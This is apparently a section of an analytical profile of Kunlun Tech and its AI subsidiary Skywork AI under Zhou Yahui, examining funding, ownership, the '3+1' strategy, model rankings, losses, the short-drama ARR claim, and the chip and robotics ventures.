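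### From Star Group to Skywork AI

Skywork AI grew out of Star Group. In 2023, Star Group's main Singapore subsidiary was Star Shine Entertainment (registration number 202124460H). labindex's *Skywork*, a directory entry on the company, gives the same number for Skywork AI Pte. Ltd., so they are the same company under different names. The directory also traces Skywork to the merger of Star Group and Singularity. Skywork AI Inc., the parent company that now raises money from investors, is therefore probably Star Group Interactive renamed. If so, Zhou's AI company began with a profitable karaoke and games business as well as a research team.

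Skywork AI's next known fundraising was in June 2025, when Kunlun Fund agreed to lend it 200 million yuan interest-free, with the loan convertible into shares. Kunlun Tech disclosed the loan to the exchange as a related-party transaction because the fund is its associate. The independent directors approved the loan, then all seven board members voted for it. The rules did not require a shareholder vote.

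In August, the loan became part of a 500 million yuan funding round, which FilingReader summarised in *Kunlun Tech invests 500m yuan in AI subsidiary* (2025). Kunlun Group Limited put in 200 million yuan, Kunlun Fund converted its 200 million yuan loan into shares, and Beijing Meelive, a subsidiary of the live-streaming company Inkeverse, invested 100 million. FilingReader's *Inkeverse subsidiary invests RMB100m in AI company* (2025) reports that Meelive received about 0.67% of Skywork AI for its investment, and that Skywork AI was valued at 15.01 billion yuan at the end of March 2025.

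That was about $2.1 billion, twice the value implied by the 2023 deal. But the valuation is weak evidence of what an independent investor would have paid. Four-fifths of the money came from Kunlun Tech and its associated fund, and the only other investor belonged to the group behind Inke, which Duke Kunshan University lists among Zhou's past investments.

Kunlun Tech still controls Skywork AI. It owns about 74%, assuming that the 2023 injection went ahead in full, that all the investors in 2025 paid the same price and that no other shares changed hands. On the same assumptions, Singularity's sellers would have about 15%, Happy Entertainment 9%, Kunlun Fund just over 1% and Meelive less than 1%. Share awards to employees or private sales could have changed these figures.

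Kunlun Tech, the parent company, disclosed that Zhou also agreed in June 2025 to personally guarantee its credit line of up to 200 million yuan from Hang Seng Bank. He charged no fee for the guarantee.

### Zhou takes over Skywork AI

Zhou became Skywork AI's chief executive in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a company announcement carried in 每经网's *天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元，向中国首个非BAT10亿美元ARR的AI公司迈进* (2026). This fits his decision to step down as Opera's co-chief executive that October. labindex calls him co-chief executive of Skywork AI, the title Yan received in 2023, but the company's announcement is the better source.

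He was also Skywork AI's chairman by March 2026, when he presented its strategy at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The announcement also calls him Skywork AI's founder, which is only loosely true. He founded the group that created it, but he was running Opera when Kunlun Tech bought Singularity and released its first models.

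## Results of the AI strategy and Zhou's case for it, 2024 to 2026

Kunlun Tech's revenue grew 45% in 2025 and 54% in the first nine months of 2026, and AI products accounted for most of the increase. But the company lost about 1.6 billion yuan in each of 2024 and 2025. At the Zhongguancun Forum on 27 March 2026, a few months after taking over Skywork AI, Zhou presented a plan to build large consumer businesses on the company's models.

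### The "3+1" plan

"3+1" stands for three content platforms and one agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Four of Kunlun Tech's own models support them. 网易's *三大模态模型全部登顶后，昆仑万维正式披露了 2026 年 AGI 战略* (2026), a favorable article from the week of the speech, gives the fullest account of the plan.

| Part of the plan | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Matrix-Game 3.0 | World model: generates an environment that responds to a player's actions |
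| Model | SkyReels V4 | Generates video with sound |
| Model | Mureka V9 | Generates songs |
| Model | Skywork 6.0 | Language model for running agents, not yet released in March |
| Platform | DramaWave | Short dramas, the "AI Netflix" |
| Platform | Mureka | Making and listening to music, the "AI Spotify" |
| Platform | 猫森学园 2.0 | Games that players change by describing what they want, the "AI Roblox" |
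| Agent | Skywork Super Agents | Makes slides, posters and other work for people who produce content |

Many AI companies charge customers for using their models. Zhou wants Kunlun Tech to own the model, the content made with it and the app where people watch or listen, so that audiences pay the company directly. This suits a company that has sold entertainment abroad since 2009, but it means competing with media companies as well as AI laboratories.

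Kunlun Tech calls the plan "4+3" in its filings, counting the four models but not the agent. The three platforms are at very different stages. DramaWave already has a large income, while the company was still testing its own AI game in October 2026.

### How the models rank

Kunlun Tech's claims to lead the world date from early 2026. At that time, SkyReels V4 ranked first for generating video with sound, from text or an image, on Artificial Analysis, a site where people choose which of two models' results they prefer. Mureka V8, the version before V9, ranked first there for both vocals and instrumental music, according to the annual report summary from 昆仑万维 (2026).

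Those positions are poor evidence of where the models stand at the end of 2026. ByteDance released a new video model, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July, and Kunlun Tech added it to its drama-production software within days. In its account of the third quarter, Kunlun Tech announced new music and world models but no new video model. It said musicians had preferred Mureka V9.5 to the leading rivals, but it did not claim that any of the new models ranked first in an independent ranking.

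Kunlun Tech's language model is not among the leaders. The columnist at 钛媒体 points out that it was outside the top ten in the August 2026 ranking by SuperCLUE, which tests Chinese models. The Skywork app had 3.06 million monthly users in June, compared with about 130 million for DeepSeek.

The world model's standing against competitors is less clear. Kunlun Tech described Matrix-Game 3.0 as level with Google's Genie 3, but the columnist judged even the later version 3.5 well behind Genie 3 in performance, though much easier to run. Matrix-Game 4.0, which the company released in October for anyone to download, is also relatively easy to run, producing 60 frames a second on a single gaming graphics card at a fairly low resolution of 480p.

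### Revenue and losses

The figures below are in millions of yuan. Annual figures come from the company's report summary, and those for 2026 come mainly from Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The first-half figures are the nine-month figures minus the third-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss for shareholders | The same without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
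| 2024 | 5,662 | −1,595 | −1,643 |
| 2025 | 8,198 | −1,593 | −1,725 |
| January to June 2026 | 5,359 | 1,088 | −458 |
| July to September 2026 | 3,578 | −1,085 | −1,088 |
| January to September 2026 | 8,937 | 3 | −1,546 |

Reports of Kunlun Tech's 2025 loss differ because the company publishes two figures. The loss was 1.593 billion yuan, or 1.725 billion excluding 133 million of one-off gains.

Kunlun Tech announced a return to profit for the first nine months of 2026, but that profit of 3 million yuan depends on a non-cash gain of 1.48 billion yuan from its chip company, Aijie Kexin. Even with that gain, the group as a whole lost 561 million yuan. Outside owners of its subsidiaries bore the loss, which left Kunlun Tech's own shareholders with the 3 million yuan profit.

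### "At least 100 million a month"

Zhou has said publicly that he loses at least 100 million yuan every month and does so willingly. *昆仑万维两年多共亏损超40亿元 董事长周亚辉表示“亏得心甘情愿”* (赵, 2026) reports the remark alongside Kunlun Tech's results, a total loss of more than 4 billion yuan over more than two years.

The calculation holds for 2024 and 2025, when losses totaled 3,188 million yuan, or about 133 million a month. In the first quarter of 2026 the company lost 887 million, about 296 million a month, and in the third quarter it lost about 362 million a month. Zhou may have meant Skywork AI alone, in which case the group's losses are only a rough check on what he said.

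Zhou owns about 19% of Kunlun Tech, counting his interest in Beijing Yingrui, so his share of an average monthly loss of 133 million is roughly 26 million. Other shareholders bear the rest, including some who did not choose to.

The remark also suggests that the losses come from developing AI, which is only partly true. Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q2 2025 earnings summary* attributes the 2024 loss to research and to losses on investments. In *年报及 1 季报点评*, the brokers 张 and 陈 (2026) blame the 2025 loss mainly on selling costs, which rose 82% to 4.18 billion yuan. That was more than two and a half times the company's research and development spending.

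The third quarter of 2026 shows the proportions most clearly. 雷 (2026), in *昆仑万维重注短剧，周亚辉重排AI资产*, works out the quarter's costs from the company's reports:

| July to September 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) | 2,662 |
| Selling costs | −2,478 |
| Research and development | −358 |
| Administration | −336 |
| Finance costs | −31 |
| Result before investments | −541 |
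| Losses on investments, mostly falls in estimated value | −630 |

Kunlun Tech's investments therefore lost more than its operating business did. Without any research spending that quarter, the operating business would still have lost about 180 million yuan.

Kunlun Tech's research spending fell 5% in the first nine months of 2026, to 1.15 billion yuan, while its selling costs doubled to 5.82 billion. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because Kunlun Tech stopped including the chip company's research in its accounts in April. The company's slogan is "All in AGI and AIGC", but it spent about five times as much on selling as on research.

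The business used only 201 million yuan of cash in the nine months, less than it lost. That gap may not last, because it came from a rise of about 1.4 billion yuan in unpaid bills, mainly for marketing the company had already received.

### Short dramas and the $800 million figure

Most of that marketing promotes short dramas, which are fictional serials that people watch on their phones in episodes of a minute or two. Kunlun Tech runs two main apps for them. DramaWave sells subscriptions, chiefly in North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, where viewers pay more. With FreeReels, which is free and carries advertising, the company seeks large audiences in Southeast Asia, South Asia, the Middle East and South America. By the summer of 2026 it also had a third app, HotDrama, which combines subscriptions with advertising.

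On 2 July 2026, Kunlun Tech announced that the annual recurring revenue (ARR) of Skywork AI's models and products had passed $800 million. ARR is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Short dramas accounted for more than $700 million of the total, and AI tools for more than $100 million.

The company appears to calculate ARR by multiplying one month's billings, the money coming in from the apps, by 12. At the end of 2025 it reported monthly billings of almost $36 million and an ARR of over $400 million, which fits this method, since 12 times $36 million is $432 million. Monthly billings passed $65 million in June 2026, or $780 million annualized, and were close to $100 million in September.

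The drama apps' recorded revenue is much lower than their ARR. They earned 1.62 billion yuan (about $226 million) in 2025, little more than half the ARR at the end of that year, and 1.54 billion yuan (about $220 million) in the first half of 2026. Fast growth explains much of the gap, since sales are lower in the early months of a year than in the last, but it does not explain all of it. If monthly billings rose steadily from $36 million to $65 million in the first half of 2026, they totaled about $300 million, over a third more than the revenue. Some of the difference is probably subscribers' advance payments, which a company can count as revenue only as it provides the service. 网易's *昆仑万维Q3财报* (2026) notes that Kunlun Tech has not disclosed how much revenue the September billings represent.

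The term "recurring" is also generous, because it better fits software that a business rents year after year than an app that must keep advertising for new viewers.

Whether this counts as AI revenue depends on the definition. Viewers pay for stories, and AI makes them cheaper to produce. By September 2026, AI had generated more than 95% of the new series on DramaWave, up from more than 80% of new content in July. Those figures cover only new releases, however, and the app already had over 30,000 series in March, many of them presumably with live actors. Revenue from AI software, the line closest to selling AI itself, was 220 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 4% of Kunlun Tech's total. Most of the $800 million can fairly be described as income from an entertainment business that increasingly depends on AI for production.

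Fang Han told investors on 2 November that a live-action series for foreign audiences costs $150,000 to $200,000 to make, while an AI series of the same size costs less than $20,000. Little of this saving has reached profit. Kunlun Tech's gross margin rose from 65.6% of revenue in the first half of 2026 to 74.4% in the third quarter, but selling costs rose from 62.3% to 69.3% of revenue, which offset most of the gain.

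Competitors can buy the same kind of AI, so cheap production does not protect Kunlun Tech for long. Fang Han told investors that companies compete on advertising, local operations and ways of charging as well as on making the content.

### Selling the card games

On 10 August 2026, while its drama business was growing, Kunlun Tech announced that it would leave one of its oldest kinds of business by selling 99% of Xianlai (闲徕互娱), an online card and board games company, for 750 million yuan. It had bought Xianlai from December 2016 onwards for a total of more than 3.5 billion yuan, so the sale price is about a fifth of the cost. That comparison leaves out the profits Xianlai earned in between. The 750 million yuan is the sale price, although a subheading in 雷's article treats it as profit.

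Xianlai still made a net profit of 72 million yuan in 2025, on revenue of 316 million. The price is about ten times that profit, which is not obviously low for an ageing games company. Games as a whole had shrunk from about a third of Kunlun Tech's revenue in 2021 to 4.3% in 2025.

Kunlun Tech announced on the same day that it planned to list shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders approved the plan on 26 August. The columnist at 钛媒体 connects the two decisions. Investors in Hong Kong often value AI companies at a multiple of revenue, even when they make losses, but value card games at a low multiple of profit. Without card games, Kunlun Tech might therefore get a higher valuation. The new shares would make up at most 10% of all shares after the listing, which the columnist takes as a sign that Kunlun Tech wants a new valuation more than new money. But Kunlun Tech also needed money. Its operations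 used 736 million yuan of cash in 2025, and the sale would bring in about 946 million, including dividends that Xianlai still owed.

### Aijie Kexin, the chip company

Zhou described the chip business in 闫's October 2026 interview. The interview ran in a promotional column, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than of the company's success.

In 2023, Zhou approached Jiang Yimin (蒋毅敏), an engineer who had helped found a chip company and later invested in others. Zhou first suggested a chip for federated computing, in which several parties compute together without pooling their data. Jiang looked into it and found the market too small. They settled on a processor for training and running large AI models.

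Nvidia dominates that market partly through CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. A rival chip is of little use if every developer has to rewrite code for it. In Silicon Valley, Zhou had noticed Triton, a programming language that OpenAI had made freely available. With Triton, a developer describes the calculation in general terms, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the hardware. If developers widely adopted this approach, a new chipmaker might be able to support it without copying all of CUDA, so Aijie Kexin (艾捷科芯) began with software.

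The company also worked on memory. AI chips are idle much of the time because data reaches them slowly, so the company planned to stack memory and processor closely together. This required outside manufacturers, including the Chinese memory maker ChangXin.

Kunlun Tech invested $100 million. Zhou agrees with Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, that starting with that much money raises a company's chance of success by more than 30%, though the figure does not appear to rest on a study. Zhou held no office at Kunlun Tech in 2023, but by this account he chose the project, the founder and the sum. This is the clearest evidence of how much he could direct the company as its controlling shareholder.

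In April 2026, Aijie Kexin raised 550 million yuan, with 450 million from outside investors and 100 million from its managers. Kunlun Tech chose not to buy new shares, and its stake fell from 58% to 48.6%. The deal valued Aijie Kexin at about 4.05 billion yuan.

Kunlun Tech lost control of Aijie Kexin when its stake fell below half, which produced the 1.48 billion yuan gain. When a parent company loses control of a subsidiary, accounting rules require it to record the stake it keeps at current value instead of book value. Kunlun Tech's 48.6% was worth about 1.97 billion yuan at the new price, far more than its book value. Kunlun Tech sold none of its stake, and the investors' money went to Aijie Kexin.

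On paper, the $100 million has nearly tripled in about three years. Zhou says an early backer should hold control and invest heavily at first, then step back as the company grows. According to the interview, customers testing or using Aijie Kexin's products include Xiaomi and the AI company Zhipu. Large-scale sales would be a better test of the chip than the funding round, however.

### Riemann Dynamics, the robotics company

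At the end of 2025, Kunlun Tech internally started Riemann Dynamics (黎曼动力), which develops AI for robots and runs as a separate business. Its Riemann-1.0 is a "world action model", which connects a prediction of how a robot's surroundings will change with the movements the robot should make. Riemann Dynamics is also building a million-hour training dataset with Lightwheel (光轮智能) and Noitom Robotics (诺亦腾机器人).

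The data matters because robots have no source of training data comparable to the web pages used to train language models. Recording a robot at work takes machines, operators and sensors, and the resulting data often does not suit a robot with different joints.

Zhou's reasoning on robotics was nearly the reverse of his reasoning on chips. With Aijie Kexin, he looked for a route that few others believed in. He says he would not have backed a common one because, as an industry outsider, he would have lost. He entered robotics when it was already crowded. Chinese robotics companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about six times as much as a year earlier. He is betting that the technology is still unsettled enough for a latecomer to win. He may be right, but this bet lacks the advantage that he says made the chip project worth trying.

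### Zhou's arguments and the sceptics

Zhou's broadest argument is that going "all in" on AI may fail, but a company that does not do so will certainly be left behind. This is a reason to invest in AI, but it does not show how much to spend or on what. Opera has added AI to its browsers and remained profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 25% while marketing and distribution costs rose 6%.

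He has also answered the complaint that he follows fashion. In the October interview he said that most people who chase a popular field fail, but that looking only for fields without competitors can mislead a founder. He believes real opportunities come from winning in a crowded market. Short drama is his best example so far. By September 2026, Kunlun Tech's short drama apps had more monthly users than any competitor's outside China, according to the research firm Sensor Tower.

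These arguments are commercial and do not deal with AI safety or regulation. Kunlun Tech warned in its half-year report for 2024 that AI could bring ethical and legal disputes, but this was a company disclosure that Fang Han signed on its behalf, not a statement by Zhou.

The columnist at 钛媒体 calls Kunlun Tech a middleman that pays other companies for AI models, pays Meta and Google for advertising, and keeps what is left. There is good evidence for this, since the company's drama-production software uses ByteDance's and Kuaishou's video models alongside SkyReels, and its ApiFree service resells access to models such as GPT and Claude.

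Kunlun Tech's difficulty is the cost of finding viewers, not its role as a middleman, since Netflix also buys much of what it shows. If viewers stay with DramaWave, the company can eventually advertise less and keep more of each payment. One hopeful sign is that DramaWave's users now watch for more than 40 minutes a day, up from more than 30 at mid-year. But selling costs rose from 50% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 65% in the same months of 2026.

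Zhou said that Kunlun Tech would be able to make a profit whenever it wanted to in 2027 and 2028, and would certainly be profitable after that. In October, on the day after the company reported its third-quarter results, its shares fell 12.5% to 33.25 yuan, about half their January high.

Some brokers remain confident. *昆仑万维(300418)：26Q3收入维持高速增长 9月短剧月流水近1亿美元 AI大幅提升产能效率* (陈, 陈 and 赵, 2026) sets a target of 73.40 yuan, more than twice that price. It forecasts small profits in 2026 and 2027 and a much larger one in 2028, which is close to Zhou's timetable. The 2026 forecast is already doubtful because it requires a profit of about 250 million yuan in the fourth quarter, after a loss of more than a billion in the third.
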